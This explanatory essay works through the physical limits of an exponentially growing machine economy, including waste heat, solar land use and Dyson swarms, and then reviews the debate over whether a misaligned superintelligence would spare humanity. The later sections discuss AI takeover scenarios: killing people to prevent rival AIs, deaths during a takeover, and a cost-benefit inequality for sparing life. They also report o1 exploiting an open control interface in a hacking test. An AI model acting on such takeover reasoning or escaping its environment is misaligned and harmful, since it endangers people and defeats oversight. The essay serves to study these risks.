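Steady doubling of energy use is an assumption, and past forecasts based on it have done badly. Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024), in *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, note that a 1975 study of the limits to growth assumed growth of 7% a year, which fitted the preceding decades, but the average since 1965 has been about 2%. They suggest that demand may level off, and estimate that even 30 billion people could live well on less than four times the energy humanity used in 2022. This is a good reason to doubt that humans alone would overheat the planet, but demand would not level off among machines that kept finding uses for more energy.

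### Ways around the heat limit

Machines could do more with the same power by becoming more efficient, and computing has far more room to improve than heavy industry. Present chips are so far above Landauer's limit that computation might double some twenty times on the same power supply. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, part of a series on how fast an automated economy could grow, the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum. An economy based mainly on computing could therefore grow for much longer before waste heat became a problem than one based mainly on heavy industry.

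Efficiency might also lead to more growth. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines superintelligent firms that compete to grow under few legal constraints. They would use the energy they saved to expand further, a rebound effect that he thinks could amount to "generalized ecological disruption". He expects technology to relieve most material shortages, because a firm with enough energy could recover minerals scattered through the environment. But waste heat would still limit how much energy firms could use.

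The machines could also block some sunlight, with reflective particles in the air or shades in space. To cancel their heat exactly, they would have to keep out as much solar energy as they added in heat. Blocking 1% of sunlight would do little harm to plants. In the bottom row of the table, they would have to block all of it, which would prevent overheating but end photosynthesis. Balbi and Lingam think the long-term choices are to stop growing or to move energy-intensive work into space.

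### Solar power takes land instead

The calculation so far applies to energy from nuclear or fossil fuels, which would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels are different because most of the light they capture would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only when they reflect less light than the surface they cover.

A solar panel that turns 20% of sunlight into electricity and reflects 10% adds heat equal to half the electricity it produces if the ground beneath it used to reflect 20%. Over a dark forest that reflected 12%, the added heat is only a tenth of the electricity, and on bright sand that reflected 35%, it is slightly more than the electricity. Balbi and Lingam give a lower figure, at most 30% of the energy captured, but that is for perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels. The total heating is limited because panels can't absorb more light than falls on them.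 Perfectly black panels over the whole planet, including the oceans, would warm it by about 27 °C. They would also take all the sunlight that most living things depend on, which would harm those living things far more than the warming.

Land is a tighter limit. In a study of whether a telescope could detect solar panels on a distant planet, Kopparapu and colleagues used a figure of 5.4 watts per square metre for solar farms, averaged over day and night and including the gaps between panels. At that output, powering the data centres of 2025 would take about 10,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Jamaica. Supplying all the energy humanity used in 2022 would take 2.4% of the world's land, and solar farms on all of the land would supply about 800 terawatts.

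Data centres would reach 800 terawatts in just under 14 doublings. The panels powering them would cover 7% of the land after ten doublings and more than half after thirteen, so most of the land would be covered in the last two or so. Crops and pasture now take up about a third of the land, and forests another large part. The panels would have to replace farmland or forest long before they covered all the land.

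Better panels would postpone this only briefly. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes a thin plastic film that machines could unroll onto the ground, with an average output of about 40 watts per square metre at sunny sites. Even if that output were possible everywhere, covering all land would yield about 6,000 terawatts, enough for fewer than three further doublings. Nothing could grow under the film, whereas some crops and grazing animals can share land with ordinary panels on frames.

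The geography is more favourable to people. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, notes that solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and poorly in rainforests, monsoon regions and the far north. He estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. If machines stopped expanding once the good sites ran out, this land would be a large refuge for life. If they kept doubling, they would need even a site as productive as a desert within a year or two, and the remaining 40% would last for less than one doubling. However, Kopparapu and colleagues, who placed their hypothetical panels in the Sahara, warn that desert ecosystems are extremely fragile.

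### Whether machines would boil the oceans

Heat from a machine economy as large as the one in the table's last row would kill people many centuries before it boiled away the oceans, which some people imagine machines doing by using seawater as coolant. Bringing all seawater to the boil and turning it into steam would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in 950 years. That economy would need almost a millennium to release this much heat, even if none of it escaped into space.

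Seawater can carry heat away from a machine, but evaporating it doesn't remove heat from the planet either. The vapour releases its heat into the air when it condenses into cloud, and the planet must still radiate that heat to space. If machines used evaporation to get rid of heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, they would evaporate about 16,000 cubic kilometres of water a year. This is around 3% of what evaporates naturally, and it would fall again as rain.

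If the economy doubled ten more times beyond the table, its heat could in principle boil the oceans faster, in about a year. But a planet radiating that much heat would eventually settle at around 1,350 °C, well above the melting point of copper, so the machines would presumably want to avoid this for their own sake.

The oceans would delay the warming. The deep sea takes centuries to warm, but the surface responds quickly. Waste heat equal to all absorbed sunlight could warm the top hundred metres by about 25 °C in a year. Under rapid growth, actual temperatures would therefore lag those in the table by a year or two, which is only enough time for another doubling.

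### How fast a machine economy could double

The fastest rates in the table come from estimates of how quickly machines could build more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do any work humans do, including operating robots, and holds other technology fixed. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Binder's method starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment each one used. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and a machinery maker needs steel. Binder replaces the human workers with robots and computers, which he treats as additional equipment for the economy to produce. He then uses a calculation devised by John von Neumann to find how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output.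 He finds that it could double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. If half the output went to human consumption, it would double every 20 months.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is of little use without new workers. Binder argues that this constraint disappears once machines can make the workers too. Trammell and Korinek reviewed a range of economic models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) and likewise found that fully automated production would greatly raise growth, even without machines that improve themselves.

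Natural resources seem unlikely to prevent the first several doublings. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* finds that poorer metal ores would reduce growth only slightly. Oil would be a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Coal would last longer, but burning it on this scale would wreck the climate well before waste heat became important. According to Binder, an economy that switched to electricity would take closer to two years to double, because solar farms take a lot of energy and equipment to build.

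Future panels might be much quicker to copy. The plastic film described above would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it if its power had to travel 1,000 kilometres. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* gives a shortest doubling time of between ten days and a month, including factories and delays. At one doubling a month, panels could go from powering today's data centres to covering all land in under a year and a half. This is only an upper limit on how fast the energy supply could grow. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and robots and chips have longer supply chains that might slow everything down. Covering all land would also take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than three times the world's known resources, although aluminium could replace some of it.

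There are also good reasons to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time for robot production at about three years. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, thirty times current output, and production can't rise far above its present trend until new factories open. Binder also expects a slow start, with the first doubling of electricity generation taking about four years and the next about two. One reader commenting on the first part of the series argued that advanced chips might be the real bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and more spending may not speed it up much.

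The economists Jones and Tonetti are far more cautious. In a very preliminary paper, they find that automation would accelerate growth so slowly that output would be only 4% higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. They attribute this to what they call weak links. If a product needs a hundred steps and machines do ninety-nine of them at almost no cost, the last step still limits output. Binder replies that if humans had to do one task in twenty, workers could move to it from the other nineteen, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. That works only if people can switch jobs easily and ordinary workers can learn the remaining task.

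A self-sufficient machine economy has, by definition, no human weak links, so the two sides disagree mostly about when such an economy could exist and much less about how fast it would then grow. Jones and Tonetti's estimate may well describe the coming decades if some tasks remain hard to automate, but it is little reassurance about what would happen once no such tasks remained.

Another reader of the series asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Human demand could limit growth as long as people controlled the economy and wanted goods only for their own use. Other readers replied that people might compete in an arms race, which has no natural end, and that factories run by machines for their own purposes would not need human customers. Binder thinks governments could slow this growth but would struggle to stop it everywhere, because any country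 that allowed it would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

### What bodies and machines can tolerate

People and machines tolerate very different conditions. A human body has to stay near 37 °C and get rid of the roughly 100 watts of heat it produces. In hot weather it does this by sweating, which fails when the air is too humid for sweat to evaporate. Physiologists express the limit as a wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water would die within hours, and experiments suggest that the practical limit is lower. Crops have their own limits, so people could starve even where they could survive the heat.

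Chips can run at 80 or 90 °C if something cooler carries their heat away. Warmer surroundings make this harder and waste some energy. A warming of 42 °C would raise Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, by 15%. Solar panels would lose a similar share of their output, since they typically lose about a third of a per cent per degree. A warming of 12 °C could make much of Earth deadly to people, but it would raise Landauer's limit and reduce solar output by only about 4% each. The machines would therefore have only a weak reason to keep the planet cool, and the gain from another doubling of power would easily outweigh it.

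Chip factories need purer water and cleaner air than people do. A large one uses tens of millions of litres of ultrapure water a day, and its rooms must have almost no dust and a very steady temperature. But factories can recycle the water and seal the rooms, so they need these conditions only indoors. A person drinks two or three litres a day, but growing that person's food takes far more water, and most of it falls as rain on open fields. People also need oxygen, which plants and algae replenish. Machines that run on electricity don't need oxygen and would corrode less without it.

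Some microbes grow at over 120 °C, and a few can photosynthesise at around 70 °C, so bacteria would probably survive a warming that killed every animal. People could survive too if machines sheltered them. Growing food under lamps takes several kilowatts per person, and with cooling and air purification the total might be 20 kilowatts. A million people would need 20 gigawatts, less than half of what data centres used in 2025. Sheltering all 8.3 billion people would take about 170 terawatts. That is eight times humanity's present energy use, but less than 2% of what a machine economy would be using by the time it had warmed Earth by 6 °C.

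## Collecting the Sun's energy and what remains for Earth

Nearly everything alive on Earth depends on the Sun, and machines that gathered most of its light could darken or overheat the planet without touching it. Space does hold far more energy than Earth, and people who expect Earth to be safe often argue that powerful machines would therefore go there and leave the planet alone. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* attributes this argument to effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible.

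### Earth's share of sunlight

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. By the time this light reaches Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, whose radius is R, catches only the light that falls on a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

With R = 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. It reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the rest, the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts used in the waste heat calculations above.

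If a machine economy kept growing exponentially, it would soon reach the limit of even the Sun's energy. Once it used as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun, it would need only 32 more doublings to use the Sun's entire output.

### From satellites to Dyson swarms

In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission allowed the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to a million solar-powered data centres into orbit around Earth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), Amazon's satellite business and the American Astronomical Society were among those that opposed the application. Forrester (2026), in *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites*, quotes the company's description of the plan as "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilisation", one that commands the power of a star. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights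 SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives a peak of 250 kilowatts for each satellite, or 250 gigawatts for a million of them. That is over four times the power data centres used in 2025, but it would have to double fifty times to match the Sun's output.

Low orbit would also do little to solve the waste heat problem. The satellites would fly between 500 and about 1,000 kilometres up, where Earth fills a quarter to a third of the sky. If they radiated heat evenly in all directions, a similar share of it would reach the planet. Unless their radiators faced away from Earth, moving machines there would therefore postpone dangerous warming by only about two doublings of energy use. At 250 gigawatts the heating is negligible, but an economy millions of times larger would have to move much farther away.

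In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilisation might surround its star with structures that caught nearly all the light, and that astronomers could look for the heat they gave off. Sandberg, in *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, points out that Dyson meant a large number of separate objects in orbit, now usually called a Dyson swarm, rather than the solid shell people often picture as a Dyson sphere. A solid shell would drift until it hit the star, because the star's pull on its different sides cancels out and nothing would push it back into place. Machines could build a swarm one collector at a time and use each collector as soon as it was working.

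Surrounding the Sun with collectors would take a great deal of material. Sandberg thinks machines able to copy themselves could turn the asteroid belt and small moons into habitats within a few years, and that larger planets would take 10 to 1,000 times as long. These are guesses about technology that doesn't exist. The effect on Earth is easier to calculate, and it depends mainly on whether the collectors are closer to the Sun than Earth is.

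### Collectors inside Earth's orbit

Collectors closer to the Sun would cast shadows on Earth. If they were spread evenly and covered 1% of the sky as seen from the Sun, Earth would lose about 1% of its sunlight. Fewer than seven doublings of that area would cover the whole sky and leave Earth with no direct sunlight.

Earth would not freeze, because the swarm would radiate its waste heat as infrared, and about as much energy would reach the planet as before. Earth might even warm, because it reflects 30% of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of the infrared. The waste-heat formula gives a warming of up to 27 °C, but the surface would probably warm less because the upper atmosphere would absorb much of the radiation before it reached the ground. Plants can't photosynthesise with infrared of this kind, so they would still need visible light. Those on a forest floor manage with a few per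 cent of full sunlight, but most crops need far more.

### Collectors outside Earth's orbit

Collectors farther from the Sun than Earth is would not block Earth's sunlight, but they would heat its night side. A complete sphere just larger than Earth's orbit would warm until its outer surface radiated as much energy as the Sun puts out, since all of that energy eventually has to leave through it. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) puts the sphere's temperature at about 400 kelvin, or 127 °C. Earth is cooler at the same distance because it absorbs sunlight over the area of a disc but radiates from its whole surface, which is four times as large, whereas the sphere absorbs and radiates over equal areas.

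The inside of the sphere would be as hot as the outside, so infrared would reach Earth from every direction, day and night, in addition to the usual sunlight. Turning some of the light into electricity would help only if the machines beamed that energy out of the solar system, since any electricity they use becomes heat.

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) works out what this would mean for a sphere made of solar cells. Peters, a solar-energy researcher at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, told pv magazine that he had found nothing on the subject in the scientific literature. He balances the energy that each part of the system absorbs against the energy it emits. From this he calculates the temperature of the cells, which determines their efficiency, and the amount of heat that reaches Earth.

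He treats the cells as a grey body, which absorbs and emits only part of the radiation a perfectly black surface would. The cells alone would get too hot to work well, so he adds a black outer layer that radiates heat into space. A solar cell can use only photons with at least a certain energy, called the band gap, and he finds that the most efficient semiconductor has a gap of about 1.3 electronvolts. At one astronomical unit (AU), Earth's average distance from the Sun, such a sphere would be at about 400 kelvin and could turn at most 25% of sunlight into electricity. The corresponding limit for cells at ordinary temperatures on Earth is about a third.

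The designs differ mostly in their distance from the Sun:

| Design | Power | Effect on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere well inside Earth's orbit | poor, because the cells overheat | loses its sunlight |
| Complete sphere outside Earth's orbit | up to about 25% of the Sun's output | warms by about 140 °C |
| Partial swarm at 2.13 AU, covering 22% of the sphere | 4% of the Sun's output | warms by less than 3 °C |

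The figure of 140 °C comes from Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, which applies it to a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit. Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) applies it to a swarm inside Earth's orbit, which can't be right, because an inner swarm that radiated evenly could send Earth no more energy than the Sun already does. According to Peters's abstract, life could persist only with a sphere beyond Earth's orbit, and even this would warm the planet, which also fits the first account. The waste-heat formula gives 140 °C for a complete sphere at about 1.2 AU, although it is only a rough guide at temperatures that would boil the oceans.

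A larger sphere would be cooler because the same heat would leave through a bigger surface. By the same formula, a complete sphere would have to be nearly 12 AU from the Sun, beyond Saturn, to warm Earth by less than 3 °C. Its area would be more than 130 times that of a sphere at 1 AU. Its temperature would be about 115 kelvin instead of 400, so computers there could erase more than three times as many bits with the same energy. Machines that mainly wanted to compute might therefore have their own reason to build far from Earth, if they had enough material.

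Peters avoids such a large structure by leaving most of the sphere open. His partial swarm would generate 15.6 yottawatts (1.56 × 10²⁵ watts), and most of its heat would escape through the gaps or from the panels' black outer faces. If the panels instead radiated equally from both sides, the waste-heat formula would give a warming of about 9 °C, well above Peters's limit of 3 °C.

The swarm would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Spread over the swarm's area, this would form a layer about 0.2 millimetres thick, similar to the silicon in an ordinary solar panel. If rocky planets are about 15% silicon by mass, as Earth roughly is, the machines would have to process more than the mass of Mars in rock. Thinner cells would considerably reduce the amount needed.

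The same silicon, at the same thickness, would make a complete sphere at 1 AU that could generate up to 25% of the Sun's output, about six times as much as the partial swarm. Machines that protected Earth by moving the collectors away and leaving gaps between them could therefore lose most of the power their material might have provided. The loss would be as small as one part in 2.2 billion only if they could gather nearly all the other light without harming Earth.

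Even the partial swarm would warm Earth by just under 3 °C. Peters notes that this is similar to the warming people are now on course to cause, and the two would add up. He thinks the builders would need some way to control the planet's temperature. They could shade it from part of the sunlight, but shade would not be enough with a complete sphere whose radius was under about 2.4 AU. Such a sphere would send Earth more heat than it now absorbs from the Sun, so the planet would overheat even in total shade.

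### Leaving a gap for Earth

A swarm inside Earth's orbit could include a gap that let sunlight through. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a forum question, describes a "moderately 'nice'" AI that spares Earth but turns the rest of the solar system into collectors. It suggests that such an AI could redirect sunlight to Earth while giving up little. Yudkowsky estimates that a gap would deprive the machines of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy they could otherwise collect, the same as Earth's share of sunlight.

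A simple hole would let through more sunlight than Yudkowsky's figure, because the Sun is much wider than Earth. For the whole Sun to be visible from Earth through a swarm at 0.5 AU, the hole would have to be about 700,000 kilometres across, half the Sun's width. One part in 180,000 of the Sun's light would pass through it, and nearly all of that light would miss Earth. The machines could catch most of it with more collectors near Earth's orbit, which would reduce the loss towards Yudkowsky's figure. Even without those collectors, the loss would be less than a thousandth of 1%.

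The hole would also have to follow Earth. Objects closer to the Sun orbit faster, as *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* (If Anyone Builds It) explains, so collectors would keep drifting across the line between Earth and the Sun. A collector at 0.5 AU in Earth's orbital plane would overtake Earth about every 200 days, and each time it would have to turn edge-on to the Sun or move aside for about seven hours. The interruption would be small for one collector, but the swarm might contain billions, and they would have to keep doing this for as long as life on Earth was to last.

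Very light collectors could avoid this problem. Sunlight exerts a slight pressure, and Sandberg calculates that a sheet weighing about 0.78 grams per square metre could hover above the Sun without orbiting it. Slightly heavier sheets could circle slowly enough to keep pace with Earth. Either approach would require a very different design from Peters's, whose silicon would weigh about 460 grams per square metre.

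Letting sunlight through isn't enough to keep Earth habitable, because the planet would also receive infrared from the rest of the swarm. If a complete swarm radiated evenly in all directions, the waste-heat formula gives a warming of about 70 °C. The If Anyone Builds It page notes that the machines would have to aim their infrared carefully. They could, for example, send it out above and below the plane in which the planets orbit.

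The swarm would need long-term upkeep even without the gap. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) mentions the criticism that a spherical swarm is unstable and might collapse into a disc under its own gravity. Sandberg considers the swarm's gravity negligible compared with the Sun's, and expects solar sails or small engines to correct orbits that cross. He is probably right about a light swarm, but his solution still depends on continuous steering. If the machines stopped maintaining the swarm, its collectors would drift and close the gap.

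### What each degree of coexistence needs

Keeping people alive takes far less energy than preserving the biosphere. Eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, need about 800 gigawatts of food energy. Earth receives more than 200,000 times as much power from sunlight. Yudkowsky uses the 800-gigawatt figure for the power needed to sustain humanity, but it is a minimum because it assumes no energy is lost in supplying the food. The table also includes the sealed habitats described earlier, at 20 kilowatts per person.

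| What survives | Power needed | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| A million people in sealed habitats | 20 gigawatts | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Eight billion people, food energy only | 800 gigawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All 8.3 billion people in sealed habitats | 170 terawatts | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The present biosphere | 170,000 terawatts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The Sun takes about 14 thousandths of a second to give off enough energy to light Earth for a year. Feeding eight billion people for a year would take less than a ten-millionth of a second's output.

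Plants and algae turn only about 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth into living matter, but the biosphere also needs the rest, which keeps the planet warm, drives the winds and evaporates the water that falls as rain. Machines designed to save energy could replace these services in a small habitat, but replacing them for forests and oceans would be much harder than leaving the sunlight alone. A machine whose only goal was human survival might therefore keep people in such habitats. Self-government doesn't require any particular amount of power. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, far less than the sunlight its farms and forests need.

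Earth's share of the solar system's matter is much larger than its share of sunlight. By Sandberg's estimates, it makes up half the combined mass of the inner planets, the Moon and the asteroids, and about 3% of the total if machines can also use the heavier material in the outer planets. The If Anyone Builds It page adds that machines would start out on Earth, so leaving its matter alone would slow them down. Sparing the planet would therefore be a much larger sacrifice for machines short of building material than for machines that needed only sunlight.

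Superintelligent systems might also want the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* calls it the most "nutritious" thing within reach, because it contains nearly all the nearby matter and could in principle supply mass and energy for enormous amounts of computation. If machines dismantled it, a gap in a swarm of solar collectors would no longer let sunlight reach Earth, and they would have to light and warm the planet artificially. Fusing about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second would release as much energy as Earth now receives in sunlight, if none were wasted, compared with the roughly 600 million tonnes the Sun fuses each second.

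Life on Earth could therefore physically continue even if machines used nearly all of the Sun's energy, and the machines would give up very little energy to allow it. But a complete swarm would leave Earth habitable only if its builders let sunlight through to Earth, directed the swarm's heat elsewhere and kept doing both indefinitely. Whether they would do so depends on their goals.

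## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would spare life that is cheap to keep

A civilisation that harvested stars would need very little of its resources to keep Earth habitable, but that alone doesn't show that machines would use them that way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with no concern for living things would destroy them for even a tiny gain. Their critics mostly think that a system able to take over the world would probably have some concern for life, or some other reason to keep it.

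### Why an indifferent machine would kill

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI giving no weight to sentient life could use living things as fuel and would take the sunlight they depend on. It would also have to consider that people who had built one superintelligence might build another.

Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he had not checked the figure for years. This is about right for land. Burning all the living matter on Earth would release very roughly 2 × 10²² joules, enough to meet humanity's energy needs for thirty years, but Earth absorbs that much from the Sun in two days. Burning the biosphere would therefore help machines most at the start of their expansion and hardly at all once they were collecting sunlight in space. But an indifferent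 machine could use both sources, and it would burn the biosphere as long as this released more energy than it took.

Even if people were no threat to a superintelligence themselves, it would have a separate reason to kill them, because they could build a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching everyone indefinitely or making every machine robust against whatever people built next.

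In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, with the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune. The French luxury-goods magnate had about $170 billion, so that share is $77. Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger just because he can afford it. He might spend $77 on an expensive biscuit, but only if he wanted it, and his wealth would explain very little about the purchase. He also couldn't buy everything that costs $77, because he would run out of money after about two billion purchases.

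*If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a pile of forty-one stones, which almost anyone could easily keep at home but almost nobody does. Most people also don't put out sugar for the nearest anthill. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that rich people give money away. His comparison supports only the narrow conclusion that being able to do something easily is not a reason to do it, which is enough to refute the claim that the size of the solar system makes Earth safe.

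### Whether machines would ever have enough

The argument also depends on machines seeking more energy than they could get without harming life. An AI that sought only a few gigawatts could leave Earth alone even if it didn't care about the life there.

Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AI on harder and harder problems makes it more persistent. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, which took a hacking test in which its target program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that somebody had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret file.

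This showed impressive persistence, but the task had a definite end. An AI could pursue such tasks relentlessly without wanting the Sun's entire output. Yudkowsky's more technical argument answers this objection better. If training gives an AI a hundred different goals, only one has to be open-ended for the AI always to have a use for more energy. And a lazy AI might still build a successor that wasn't lazy, because that could be the easiest way to get its work done.

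### From people to the rest of nature

*If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?* (plex, 2024) argues that nature would not recover after a superintelligence killed everyone, although some people who fear human extinction take comfort in thinking it would. After a nuclear war, forests could grow back over the cities because nobody would be competing with them for light and land. A superintelligence would still be there, competing with living things for the sunlight and atoms they need.

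In the discussion that followed, plex put the chance that nature would survive if AI wiped out humanity at less than 0.1%. One reader put it at around 1%, partly because conservation might be a fairly simple goal for a machine to acquire. The same reader put the chance in the tens of per cent if machines killed most people but kept some alive.

### The replies from Christiano and Shulman

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people nearer 50% than 99%, and complained that Soares had not explained why it should be 50% rather than 1%. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain.

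Christiano also thinks such preferences are common. A trillionth of the world's annual output is about $100, and people collectively spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Because minds seem to form preferences in messy ways, he doubts anyone can be confident that an AI would not care about its makers at all.

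He thinks AI could kill people through sheer indifference, but he considers other causes more likely. AI systems at war with each other might seize whatever they needed to win. A weak AI might kill people during a takeover because it had no safer way to stop them resisting. An AI might also have preferences that were bad for people in particular, such as a preference for turning Earth into a giant data centre.

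Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the long-term effects of AI, agreed with nearly all of this. He added that keeping people alive would take such a small share of resources that a machine could have enough reason to do it without any affection for them. People might be useful for trade or science, or the machine might be unsure how other powerful beings would react to their deaths. He also thought that guarding against a rival would take few resources, since several superintelligent police officers for every human would use little energy compared with the human's own body and could also look after the habitat.

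Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people at all. He thinks it moderately likely that a misaligned AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an optimised imitation of them, which he counts as killing us. Christiano's comment therefore does not rebut most of Soares's conditional argument. Shulman's challenges it more directly, because people could still be useful to an indifferent machine.

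### Writing the decision as an inequality

A machine that compared the gains and losses would spare life if

w + u > c + d + r.

Here w is the weight it places on living things for their own sake, u is their usefulness to it, c is the resources they need, d is what it loses by delaying its expansion to protect them, and r is the risk humans pose. Each term is a share of everything the machine could ever expect to have. For example, w = 10⁻⁹ means it would give up at most a billionth of its resources to keep life going. Usefulness includes anything it receives in return for sparing life, whether from people or from someone else.

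If w and u are both zero, the machine kills whenever it would lose anything by sparing life, as Soares and Yudkowsky conclude. Otherwise, the size of the loss matters.

Sustaining the whole biosphere would take about 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output, and feeding eight billion people about 10⁻¹⁵. If machines spread to other stars, these amounts would be far smaller shares of the energy available to them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the main drawback of sparing people would probably be delay.

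Delay is costly because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies keep passing beyond the distance that anything leaving Earth could ever reach. That distance is now about 16.5 billion light-years, and every year of waiting takes roughly one light-year off it. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the share of the reachable universe lost each year is about

3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

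or one part in 5.5 billion. Greenblatt gives a similar figure in the comments on his post, where he puts the cost of a delay of up to three years at something like a billionth.

Estimates of the delay are guesses. Christiano thinks that keeping Earth liveable would delay the machines by closer to a month than a year, or by hours or days if the takeover is very sudden. Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay them by less than a month, most of it spent moving people into shelters. Leaving the planet intact might delay them by up to three years, because they would have to do more of their building in space.

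The table shows how much weight and usefulness together would have to exceed in four cases.

| Case | Resource cost | Cost of delay | Risk from humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosphere kept, one year's delay | 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Only people kept, one month's delay | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The same, with a one-in-a-million chance that humans cost the machine everything | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
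| Only people kept, one month's delay, for a machine that values the future 10% less for each year it has to wait | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 9 × 10⁻³ |

In the second row, the loss from delay is 15,000 times the loss from giving up resources. In the last two rows, making the resource loss a million times larger, 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻¹⁵, would raise the total by 0.1 per cent or less. The resource loss determines what a machine spares only if the machine is patient, faces little danger, and has a concern for life, w, within a narrow range. If w is 10⁻¹⁰, for instance, such a machine would keep people in shelters and let the biosphere die.

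The inequality gives different results for forests and people. A forest can't build a rival superintelligence, so its r is zero, but sustaining a living planet takes far more energy than sustaining people in shelters. A machine that worried about rivals and slightly valued nature might kill the people and keep the forest.

### Haste and fear

An impatient AI would need a strong reason to wait even a month. Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make a takeover less attractive, because much of what the AI stood to gain would have lost its value by the time the takeover was over. Such an AI might prefer to make a deal with people.

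Competition could make an AI less willing to delay its growth to save people. Suppose two machine economies double in size once a year and one pauses for a month to move people to safety. It will then be 6% smaller than its rival for as long as both keep growing at that rate. If they double every month, it will be half the size. In a war, that difference could make it lose everything, whereas a machine with no rival would lose about one part in 70 billion from the same pause. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doesn't expect long fights over resources.

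The threat people pose to an AI system depends mostly on how capable the system is. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. A system that advanced would have little reason to kill people for its own safety. A system only a little more capable than humanity could be threatened by sabotage, missile strikes and competing AIs, and it might not have the resources for the guards that Shulman describes.

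But trying to kill everyone is also risky for a weak machine, because the attempt could fail and would provoke people who might otherwise have cooperated. The term r should therefore be the risk of leaving people alive minus the risk of attacking them, and it could be negative. Greenblatt notes that human coups usually kill a small part of the population, and that an AI might want human allies for a while. His readers replied that people who seize a country generally want subjects to rule, while an AI with enough robots would not need any. This objection is fair, but it applies only once the robots exist.

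### Whether machines would care slightly

Most of the optimism in this debate depends on w being slightly above zero. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. Horses survived the arrival of the car partly because some people like horses, and he sees no comparable reason to expect machines to like us.

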